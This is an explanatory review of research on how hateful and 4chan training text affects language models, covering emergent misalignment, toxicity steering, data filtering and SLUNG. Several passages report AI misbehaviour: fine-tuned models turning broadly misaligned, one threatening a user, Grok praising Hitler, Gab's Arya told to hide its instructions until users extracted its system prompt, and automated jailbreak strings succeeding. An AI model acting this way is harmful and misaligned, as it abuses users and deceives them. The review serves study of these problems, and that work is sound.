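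Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did once the researchers had a language model rewrite it as questions and answers. A chatbot trained on a story about a villain may learn more about stories, whereas a villainous answer to a user's question is an example of how the chatbot itself should behave. The rewriting also changed the phrasing, so the wording that language models favor could be part of the cause.

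These documents were not /pol/ threads, which fall somewhere between the two formats. People on /pol/ reply to each other, so a developer can easily turn a post and its reply into a question and an answer. Whether that would be enough is unknown. An experiment could fine-tune the same chatbot on replies from /pol/, replies from 4chan's sports board, and machine-written versions of both, then ask it about unrelated subjects.

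### Crude text and biased graders

The closest experiments, posted informally on online forums, used crude language instead of hate speech. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, the pseudonymous author megasilverfist fine-tuned a model on profanity. The model's behavior worsened broadly, but it adopted a different character from models trained on insecure code. In a follow-up, megasilverfist compared the internal changes in different misaligned models and found at least two distinct directions. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports emergent misalignment after training on harmless answers that mentioned excrement for no reason.

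Part of the profanity result could come from the graders. Studies of emergent misalignment usually use a language model to score each answer, and the author found that these models gave lower scores to answers containing profanity even when instructed to score only the content. A helpful answer full of swearing could count as misaligned, much as Perspective gives friendly swearing a high toxicity score. Any test with /pol/ posts would have the same problem.

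*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and 13 training datasets under one procedure and found that results depend on the grader and the cutoff scores. It also found that two fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on the usual eight questions could misbehave in quite different ways. The paper counts misalignment as emergent only if it appears on prompts outside the subject of the training data, produces content outside that subject, and isn't just a loss of ability. GPT-4chan's conspiracy theory about climate change doesn't meet this definition because the model was trained on antisemitic conspiracy theories.

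Fine-tuning can make a model more toxic even when the data is harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o mini that was trained on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, and then threatened to kill a user for voting. A study of fine-tuning on /pol/ posts would therefore need a second model trained on harmless text, to separate the effect of the posts from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

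Cleaning the pretraining data may not protect a model from later harmful fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose pretraining data differed in how it portrayed AI. All four, including the one whose pretraining data had been filtered, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. The filter targeted writing about AI, however, so removing hate speech might have a different effect.

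### Hateful chatbots that were following instructions

A system prompt can lead a chatbot to produce hateful text without any fine-tuning on fringe posts. Most chatbots have a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's message. It changes which words are likely to come next but doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when the developer deletes it.

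In early 2024 Gab offered a range of AI characters, including an imitation of Adolf Hitler. That April, users persuaded its default chatbot, Arya, to repeat its system prompt. The prompt instructed Arya to believe that accounts of the Holocaust were exaggerated, that climate change was a scam and that the 2020 US election had been rigged. It also instructed Arya never to reveal these instructions. Several people obtained the same text, so the chatbot is unlikely to have made it up. The instructions are enough to explain why Arya expressed those views, so its answers don't show whether Gab had also fine-tuned the model on its users' posts.

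The cause is less clear for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public replies, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts and apologized four days later. It blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours and had added old instructions to Grok's prompt. Those instructions told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said this led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users, and that the underlying language model was not at fault.

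Removing the instructions stopped the antisemitic posts, which supports xAI's account. But the instructions did not mention Jews or Hitler, so the antisemitic tropes must have come from Grok's training, the posts it was answering, or both. xAI said it had run experiments to identify the lines responsible but did not publish the experiments, and outsiders can't check how much fringe text was in Grok's training data. Giving the same instructions and X posts to several other models would show whether Grok was unusually likely to respond this way.

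## Pretraining models on 4chan text

GPT-4chan and the emergent misalignment experiments started from pretrained models. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead added 4chan text during pretraining. Their small models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan posts rose, but the toxicity became easier to remove afterward. After the right treatment, a model with 10% 4chan text was less toxic than one with none. It is unclear whether the toxic posts caused this, because 4chan differs from ordinary web text in many other ways. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

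### Why toxic text might help

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data because models imitate their training text. Li and colleagues argue that filtering also has a drawback. A model that has rarely encountered toxic text may not form a clear internal concept of toxicity, which makes toxicity harder for developers to control later. They also cite evidence that post-training tends to bypass the mechanisms that produce toxic text instead of removing them, and reason that developers might therefore do better to make those mechanisms easy to find.

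Inside a model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, called activations. Models often seem to represent a concept, such as formality, as a direction, with more formal text having activations further along it. A model usually has more concepts to represent than numbers in the list, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Pushing the activations along one direction therefore also moves them along others.

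Li and colleagues measure this overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, scaled to length 1, the concept's entanglement is

*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| for any other concept *j*.

The product *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Entanglement is therefore 0 for a concept at right angles to all the others and 1 for a concept that lies on the same line as another. The formula ignores the sign because opposite directions also lie on the same line.

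Suppose a model has only two dimensions and three concepts, with directions at 0°, 20° and 100°. The first two concepts each have an entanglement of cos 20°, or 0.94, and the third has an entanglement of 0.17. Pushing the activations one unit along the third direction would move them by only 0.17 units along each of the others, while pushing them one unit along the first would move them 0.94 units along the second.

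### The toy experiment

Li and colleagues trained tiny models on sequences of four symbols to test whether rare data leads to entangled concepts. The sequences came from three rules, each of which cycled through the symbols in its own order. A sequence could start with any symbol, so the models had to represent 12 sequences with only four numbers per token. However a model arranges the 12 corresponding directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of at least √(8/44), or about 0.43, in absolute value.

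The researchers then varied how much data came from one of the rules, training ten models on each mixture. When that rule was rare, its sequences were more entangled than those from the other rules. As the amount of its data increased, their entanglement fell sharply toward the other rules' average of about 0.8.

This gives the hypothesis only limited support. The rare sequences became as clear as the common ones, but no clearer. They were also unrelated to the other sequences, whereas toxic text shares most of its words and grammar with other text.

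### Six mixtures of web text and /pol/ posts

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used Olmo-1B, a model design with about a billion weights and 24 layers. Each layer has 16 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. They trained every model on about 20 billion tokens of C4, Google's filtered web corpus. They added posts from Papasavva and colleagues' /pol/ dataset in shares of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. The amount of C4 text stayed the same as the 4chan share rose. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

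Even the 10% mixture had far more hateful text than a normal corpus. If 24% of the 4chan text was hateful, the rate human coders found on /pol/ in 2019, about 2.4% of the mixture was hate speech. Nikolaev and Mattheis' estimate implies that 0.05% of Dolma is extremist or hateful text, so the mixture's share would be almost 50 times as high. Li and colleagues call the 25% mixture deliberately exaggerated and don't recommend it.

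The 4chan text did little measurable harm to the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Average scores on eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%. The MMLU scores were only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models therefore had little knowledge to lose, and their scores can't show whether 4chan text would harm a more capable model.

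### Looking for toxicity with linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of its output. Li and colleagues trained theirs on 8,960 statements that people had rated for toxicity. The statements came from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups.

They ran each statement through the model and recorded the activations of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe on four fifths of the statements and tested it on the rest. The probe multiplies each number in the head's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and labels the statement toxic if the total exceeds a threshold. If such a simple rule works well, the head represents toxicity clearly, and the weights give the direction that represents toxicity.

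Probes were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the one trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). That interval is too narrow if the researchers counted each attention head as a separate observation, because all the heads in a model come from the same training run. The 4chan model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, which is the more useful finding because steering uses only the best heads.

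A probe can be accurate even if its direction overlaps with those of other concepts. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy models, so the evidence that 4chan text reduced it in Olmo-1B is indirect.

They also trained probes on the comments Jigsaw had released for public competitions, then listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list included "stupid", "worst" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews". The C4 model's list included "Gay".

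Both models partly failed to distinguish mentions of a minority from insults to it, as did early versions of Perspective. Steering a model away from a direction that mixes the two might stop it from mentioning Jews at all. That would lower its toxicity score without making it fairer to Jews, and it would make the model less useful to anyone asking about them. Li and colleagues did not test for this.

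### Steering the models

Steering uses the directions that the probes find. Li and colleagues used a version called inference-time intervention. They selected the 30 of 384 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model computed each token, they shifted those heads' activations away from toxicity. In simplified form, they replaced a head's activations *a* with *a* + *αd*, where *d* is the head's nontoxic direction and *α* is the strength of the push. They tried strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which they call weak, medium and strong. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can turn it off at any time.

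The researchers gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text. They used Perspective to score the output for toxicity, reported here from 0 to 100. To see how much each treatment damaged the model, they measured its loss on ordinary web text. In the table, the clean model was trained on data with no 4chan text, and the mixed model on data with 10%.

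| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, mixed | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, mixed | Loss, clean | Loss, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
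| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the mixed model was clearly more toxic than the clean model on both tests. With weak steering, it was less toxic. Weak steering lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score by about 5 points and the mixed model's by 33, while adding only 0.03 to each model's loss. Models trained with two older methods, which label toxic text in the pretraining data, scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, both worse than the weakly steered mixed model's 16.3.

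With steering, toxicity scores on ToxiGen fell as the share of 4chan text in the pretraining data rose to 10%, then climbed again but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues don't claim that 10% is right for other models, and they advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

Strong steering produced the lowest scores, but a ToxiGen score of 2.6 is worth little if the model becomes much worse at predicting ordinary text. The mixed model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the probability it typically gave the correct next token fell from about 7.3% to 4.0%.

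Medium steering also increased the mixed model's loss more than the clean model's, by 0.23 compared with 0.12. One would expect a smaller increase in the mixed model if toxicity were less entangled with other concepts there. However, the same setting may push one model further than the other, so comparing the models at similar losses is fairer.

On that comparison, the benefit is large on ToxiGen but absent on RealToxicityPrompts. The mixed model under medium steering had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. The mixed model scored 8.2 on ToxiGen, compared with 19.8 for the clean model, but 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 13.3. With gentler steering, the mixed model had an advantage on RealToxicityPrompts too, reaching a score of about 20 at a loss of 2.65, compared with 2.72 for the clean model.

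One possible reason for the difference is that the steering directions seem to have come from probes trained on ToxiGen. Steering may therefore work better on text that resembles ToxiGen's statements than on the more varied openings in RealToxicityPrompts.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and preference training

Li and colleagues also began each prompt with an instruction to be respectful and avoid stereotypes. This lowered the mixed model's scores by about 20 points on both tests, to slightly below the clean model's on ToxiGen and well below on RealToxicityPrompts. The instruction did not increase loss. The clean model improved on ToxiGen but hardly at all on RealToxicityPrompts.

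After supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned from examples of good answers, the mixed model scored only about two points lower than the clean one on each test.

The gap was much larger with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the answer raters preferred more likely relative to the one they rejected. The clean model scored about the same after DPO as after supervised fine-tuning. The mixed model, with almost the same loss, scored 27.5 on ToxiGen and 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, where the clean model scored 29.7. As with steering, too much 4chan text weakened the effect. With 20%, the scores rose to 29.3 and 16.0.

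The DPO result is the paper's best evidence that pretraining on 4chan text can help. It doesn't depend on probes or a choice of attention heads, the benefit appears on both tests, and developers commonly use preference training like DPO on real chatbots. Li and colleagues used a general collection of preferred answers, not one designed to reduce toxicity.

The test of deliberate attacks is less convincing. It used an automated method to find strings of text that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks succeeded on 80% of requests to the clean model and 82% to the mixed one. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be due to chance. Some attacks on the mixed model may also have failed because strong steering had left it unable to write a coherent answer.

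### Toxic posts or forum style?

The 4chan dataset that Li and colleagues used is quite mixed, although they describe 4chan as almost completely toxic and C4 as almost completely clean. When Papasavva and colleagues scored the 4chan posts with Perspective, only 37% exceeded 0.5 for toxicity. About 33% exceeded 0.5 for profanity, and 16% for spam.

The 4chan posts differ from C4 in several ways besides toxicity. They are short, informal, full of slang and written in reply to each other. They also contain the swear words that Google's filter had removed from C4. The mixed model was also trained on about a tenth more text than the clean one. The researchers compared MMLU scores at equal token counts but did not report toxicity scores that way.

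Any of these differences could have helped. Most of the mixed model's toxic training text came from forum threads, so a developer who steers the model away from "toxicity" may be steering it away from forum style instead. This could also explain why prompting worked so well. Base models like these don't reliably follow instructions, but a formal sentence about ethical guidelines is a strong clue that the text after it is not a 4chan thread.

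The prompt probably did more than change the mixed model's style, though. It lowered the model's score on RealToxicityPrompts to six points below the clean model's. If it had only made the mixed model write like one that hadn't been trained on 4chan text, the two scores should have been about the same.

Researchers could separate the explanations by training models on C4, each with the same amount of one of four kinds of text added: /pol/ posts with high toxicity scores, /pol/ posts with low scores, posts from a polite forum, and /pol/ posts rewritten to remove the toxicity. If only the first kind made a model easier to detoxify, toxicity would be the likely cause. The first two would be easy to assemble because Papasavva and colleagues' dataset includes a toxicity score for every post with text. *Generative Data Refinement* shows that a language model can produce the fourth, but its collection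 of rewritten posts, pol100k, is far too small. If it holds 100,000 pairs of messages averaging 60 tokens, it has six million tokens, while a 10% mixture needs about two billion.

The results are also uncertain because Perspective was the only tool used to score the output. ToxiGen's statements mostly avoid slurs, and Perspective often misses hate in polite language. The treatments may therefore have changed the models' tone more than their content. People could check this by reading a few hundred outputs without knowing which model wrote them.

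### Support for the proposed mechanism

Li and colleagues propose that a model forms a clearer direction for a concept when its training data contains more text about it, and that a clearer direction makes the model easier to steer. Other researchers have found evidence for each claim, though not for toxicity in models with different training data.

For the first step, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. The more often the two names appeared together in the pretraining data, the more closely the model represented the relation as a simple linear pattern. The link was strong enough that it could be used to estimate how often terms appeared in another model's training data. But this is a correlation, and frequent pairs may differ from rare ones in other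 ways.

Two studies support the second step. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared 36 datasets, each representing a different behavior. Steering worked better when examples with and without the behavior were already well separated along the steering direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how directly a model's activations expressed each of 24 families of concepts. Across five models, this measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect steering could achieve. Both studies compared different concepts within a model, whereas Li and colleagues' claim is about one concept in models with different training data.

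### Models that learned only from safe text

The closest thing to a replication is *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which tested harmful requests rather than hate speech. The researchers scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. After post-training, all the models refused almost every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on harmless math problems, which tends to weaken refusals. After this, the model trained on unfiltered pages complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model trained only on pages that scored 0.

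This fits the idea that a model must see some harmful text to learn how to respond to it. But a filter that strict also removes a lot of harmless information about history, crime and war, and that loss could be the cause. Maini and colleagues got a better result, 33.6%, when they kept the safest pages and added moderately harmful ones that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger. Developers may therefore be able to teach a model about harmful material without using the original text.

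Several of the same researchers reported a similar pattern in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). Of four pretraining schedules, the one that used only safe text produced the least safe base model under ordinary sampling. The other three added rewritten pages and examples of refusals at different points, so the result doesn't show that raw toxic text would have helped. The two papers also share data and methods, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first.

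Sam and colleagues' probes are relevant to Li and colleagues' reasoning. The earlier a model saw the added material, the more clearly its activations separated safe text from harmful text. Yet under ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that started on the material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, not those with the clearest separation. Clear separation helped most when the researchers used a search method that discards continuations the model associates with harm. Similarly, Li and colleagues' mixed model was the more toxic one until someone intervened.

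### When filtering works

Some experiments have found that removing text from pretraining data works very well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining data. The models knew little about the subject, and further training on 300 million tokens of such text did not fully restore the knowledge.

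O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two sets of results are compatible because facts and tendencies are different. A model can't describe a laboratory method that it has never read about, and only a few documents contain the details. But it needs no special knowledge to write something hateful, because it can combine words it has already learned, such as "Northlanders" and "vermin". On this view, training on toxic text may help reduce toxicity, even though training on text about weapons would be a mistake. They offer this as speculation, and did not train models on different amounts of toxic text themselves.

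Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering makes a model harder to control. They removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. When they removed only individual medical tokens, the largest model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. When they removed whole documents, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

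Rathi and Radford argue that their success with filtering tokens doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. A model with no medical training can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. That wouldn't work for hate speech, because a filtered model will still have seen "vermin" on pages about pest control. It has to recognize a hostile use of familiar words, which is harder without examples. In support of this explanation, they found that their filtered models could easily tell medical text from other text but had trouble distinguishing two medical fields.

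Large reductions in toxicity are also possible without adding 4chan text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. It reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with an untreated model, and up to threefold compared with alternatives that included DPO. Li and colleagues' mixed model under medium steering scored about a fifth as high on ToxiGen as the untreated clean model. The two results come from different models and tests, so they don't show which strategy is better.

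### Share or total amount?

Li and colleagues' models are tiny by 2026 standards and were trained on little text. Their 20 billion tokens of C4 are less than 1% of Dolma's three trillion. A larger model can keep more concepts separate, so toxicity may already be less entangled with other concepts. Full post-training could also make the pretraining mixture matter less. *Alignment Pretraining* added positive text about AI to both a filtered and an unfiltered corpus. The gap between the resulting models largely disappeared after post-training, though the filter had removed discussion of AI rather than hate speech.

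The experiment also can't show whether a model needs a high proportion of toxic text or just enough of it, because the proportion and the amount rose together. The 10% mixture contained about two billion tokens of 4chan text, of which perhaps half a billion were hateful. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that Dolma contains about 1.5 billion tokens of extremist or hateful text, or 0.05% of the dataset. If the total amount matters, Dolma probably contains enough, and adding 4chan posts would bring little benefit, but 0.05% is far too low if the proportion matters. Researchers could test this by combining the same two billion tokens of 4chan text with ten times as much C4 as before and checking whether the model is still as easy to detoxify.

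## Filtering, labelling and other ways to handle hateful training text

Li and colleagues added 4chan text to their training data on purpose, but most developers try to remove such text. Filtering reduces the amount of toxic text a model writes, but it also removes a lot of harmless writing, especially by and about minorities, and can leave a model worse at recognizing hate speech. Several newer methods keep the hateful text but change what the model learns from it. Their results are promising, though mostly from models with about a billion weights.

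### Blocked sites

The filter that takes the least computation checks only a page's address. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute built the training data for a newer version of OLMo, the model it had trained on Dolma. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and removed those whose addresses contained banned words or parts of words, which came to 2.5 billion, or about 1%.

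Developers can also block communities by name. *Dolma* (2024), which introduced the corpus of the same name, excluded 26,123 Reddit communities. The blocklist combined several lists of banned communities with any community in which users had marked more than 10% of posts as unsuitable for work.

It is hard to judge a page's content from its address, and the hateful documents that Mattheis found in Dolma were scattered across many sites. Matching parts of words also blocks harmless sites, such as one about the English town of Scunthorpe.

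### Blocked words

When Google made C4, it discarded any document that contained a term from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep obscene words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where omitting a word like "sex" does little harm. Using the list to filter training data also removes every medical page that contains the word.

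*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word-list filter. The filter had removed 8% of documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, so the filter tends to remove long documents as well as obscene ones.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. The largely sexual groups held only 31% of the documents, and other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most closely associated with removal. They also read a sample of documents and judged 22% of those containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some of the removed documents discussed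 same-sex marriage.

The list also removed documents in minority dialects at much higher rates. Dodge and colleagues used a program that guesses a text's dialect from its words, and found that the filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets, which differ a lot from web pages. If it treated swearing as a sign of African American English, some of the gap would be circular, because the filter also looks for swearing.

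Only 0.07% of the documents left in C4 were in African American English. If the word list removed 42% of them, they would still have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus without it. Most of the shortage therefore came from the web crawl, the other filters or the way the program assigned dialects.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web text with word lists, partly because people can express hate without any listed word. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German language model, uses a milder version that filters by the ratio of profane words to all words, so it doesn't remove a long article for a single swear word.

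### Classifiers with a threshold

Dolma's filter used two classifiers instead of a word list. Both were simple, fast models trained on comments released by Jigsaw, one to detect hate and the other to detect content unsuitable for work. They scored each sentence from Common Crawl, and the filter deleted any that scored above a threshold.

Deleting individual sentences instead of whole documents keeps most of a long article that contains one hateful quotation, but it can make the surrounding text confusing. If the filter deletes "Northlanders are vermin" but leaves the reply, "That's a disgusting thing to say", the model can't learn what the second writer objected to.

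Dolma's creators tested two thresholds for filtering toxic text by training models with 1.2 billion weights. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and one of 0.0004 removed 29% to 35%. The stricter threshold generally gave better benchmark scores, but they chose 0.4, which left more toxic text in Dolma, because they needed two to three trillion tokens. Dolma's other filters mostly removed different text, so the losses added up. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that one in 2,000 of the remaining documents was extremist or hateful.

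A filter that uses a classifier also inherits the classifier's biases. If the classifier mislabels friendly African American English as abuse, the filter will delete it from the corpus, much as a word list does.

### Recent practice

Open corpora from 2025 and 2026 don't follow a common standard. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages. The model's developers trained the classifiers on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples, counting a text as toxic if it showed any sign of violence, abuse, or bias about race, gender, sexuality, religion or disability. They removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language.

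Removing a fixed 5% of the documents in every language doesn't account for differences in how much of each language's text is toxic. Suppose 1% of the documents in one language are toxic and 10% in another. Even if the filter ranked documents perfectly by toxicity, it would remove four harmless documents for every toxic one in the first language and leave half the toxic documents in the second.

The Apertus developers did not use these classifiers on code, mathematics or two collections of educational pages, which they considered already filtered. Their corpus covers 1,811 languages, but they did no toxicity filtering outside the 20 with the most data, so a hateful page in a less common language was much more likely to stay in.

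### How filtering changes a model

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested filters by training a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered version of a corpus. In one set of experiments, they started with a version of C4 made without the word list, scored its documents with Perspective, and removed those scoring above various thresholds. They also tried the word list and an "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

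They measured how often each model produced toxic text, then fine-tuned it to recognize toxicity and to answer questions. The table shows percentage changes relative to a model trained on all the text.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Toxicity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
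| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Any listed word | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | |
| Score below 0.06 | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Stricter filtering cut toxic output by as much as half. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier reduced toxic output almost as much as the word list did, while removing a third less data.

Filtering reduced recognition most on difficult examples. With the strictest filter, the score on the latest round of DynaHate, a set of examples designed to be hard for classifiers, fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. These losses remained even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on examples from each test. The smaller changes in the table are less reliable, because Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points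 on a single test.

Question answering may have declined because the filtered models had less text to learn from, as Longpre and colleagues suggest. But the inverse filter also removed text, and scores went up. Another possible cause is that the toxic documents were more useful than the average page, perhaps because many were long and well written.

In *Dolma*'s tests, stricter filtering improved benchmark scores, which seems to contradict this result. But *Dolma* deleted sentences instead of documents, removed sexual content along with hate, and used different benchmarks. It also trained each test model on up to 150 billion tokens, so a stricter filter did not necessarily mean less training. Together, the two results suggest that filtering has a small effect on general ability, and that the effect depends on how the developer filters.

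Filtering out low-quality text doesn't replace filtering out toxic text. When Longpre and colleagues removed text that a classifier rated as low in quality, toxic output rose by 7% to 11%. The classifier gave higher scores to text resembling books and Wikipedia, and in another corpus they studied, books were both high in quality and unusually toxic.

Efforts to make models less toxic can also make them worse at handling minority dialects. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 study in which Xu and colleagues concluded that several detoxification methods, including filtering and further training on clean text, made models less useful for language used by marginalized groups.

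### Labeling toxic text

Prabhumoye and colleagues kept the toxic text in the training data and used labels to indicate which text was toxic. They split a corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. About 4% scored 0.5 or higher. They then put labels at the start of many samples.

The first method, MEDA, added the label "toxicity: 0.5" to samples that scored at least 0.5 and "toxicity: 0.1" to those below 0.1. The second, INST, used ordinary language, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Samples with scores in between had no label. Some of the toxic and non-toxic samples were also left without labels so that the model would learn from unlabeled text too.

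Labelling hardly changes the training objective. The usual loss for each token *x*ₜ is −log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens), and for a labelled sample it becomes −log *p*(*x*ₜ | label, earlier tokens). The model learns which words tend to follow each label, and the developer later puts the non-toxic label before a user's prompt.

The researchers trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion weights and had each generate 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts. INST with its non-toxic label reduced the probability of at least one toxic continuation by 61% on average, compared with an ordinary model. MEDA reduced it by 54%, and filtering out the toxic samples and replacing them with clean ones reduced it by 17%. In a model with 8.3 billion weights, the reductions were 70% for INST and 20% for filtering.

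Most of the benefit depends on using the label. Without it, INST's reduction was 54 percentage points smaller. Anyone who has the model can also use the toxic label to generate more toxic text, a risk the researchers acknowledge. The method also needs a classifier to score the whole corpus, so Perspective's mistakes end up in the labels.

Labeling did not clearly improve the models' ability to recognize offensive text. Scores on four tests of this ability rose by 1.4% with MEDA and 1.3% with INST, but by 2.5% with filtering and replacement. The gain from filtering suggests that removing toxic text does not always make a model worse at recognizing it. In a separate test, the researchers removed 2.5% of documents without replacing them, and recognition fell by 8%. The lack of replacement may have contributed, but losing so little text seems unlikely to cause so large a drop. The test compared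 only two small models, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proposed SLUNG, a method that changes the training loss. A classifier marks parts of the training text as high-risk. The model can use all the text as context, but training rewards it only for predicting the unmarked parts.

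In the sentence "He wrote that Northlanders are vermin, and the moderators banned him", a classifier might mark "Northlanders are vermin". The model is then not trained to predict those words, but it still uses them to predict that the moderators banned the writer, so it can learn how people react to such a remark.

If *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the losses are:

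- for an ordinary token, −log *p*
- for a high-risk token in the "masked" version, 0
- for a high-risk token in the "unlikelihood" version, −log(1 − *p*)

The masked version doesn't train the model either to produce or to avoid a high-risk word. The unlikelihood version gives the model a penalty that rises with the probability it assigns to the word. The penalty is 2.3 for a probability of 0.9, and only 0.05 for a probability of 0.05.

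Wang and colleagues took a nearly finished OLMo 1B and trained it on its last four billion tokens, after replacing about 5% of them with Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. About 34 million of the 212 million Reddit tokens were in sentences the classifier rated as definitely toxic, and 81 million were in possibly toxic ones. For the masked version, they treated both groups as high-risk. For the unlikelihood version, they penalized only the definitely toxic group, because penalizing the possibly toxic one made the model slightly worse.

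Linear probes detected toxic comments better from the activations of both SLUNG models than from those of a model trained on the same Reddit documents in the usual way. Both SLUNG models also wrote less toxic text than that model. The original OLMo model wrote the least toxic text, but probes trained on its activations were the worst at detecting toxic comments. These differences remained after further training on instructions and answers.

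A model given only the non-toxic sentences from the Reddit documents in training was no better than the original at recognizing toxicity, so the other models improved because of the toxic sentences and not because of Reddit's style in general.

SLUNG did not completely separate understanding toxic text from generating it. When the researchers increased the toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, the masked model's output became somewhat more toxic, though much less so than with ordinary training. The unlikelihood model became worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts than the other models trained on Reddit text, perhaps because it had learned to avoid Reddit's style.

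A test with fictional authors shows the trade-off more clearly. The researchers fine-tuned models on facts about these authors and marked their names as high-risk. After ordinary training, a model used an author's name in 34% of its answers and got 28% of its answers fully right. With masking, it learned most but not all of the facts, using a name in 4% of its answers and getting 21% fully right.

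The experiments trained one small model for a short period. SLUNG also depends on the classifier, so the model will learn to write any calmly worded hate that the classifier misses.

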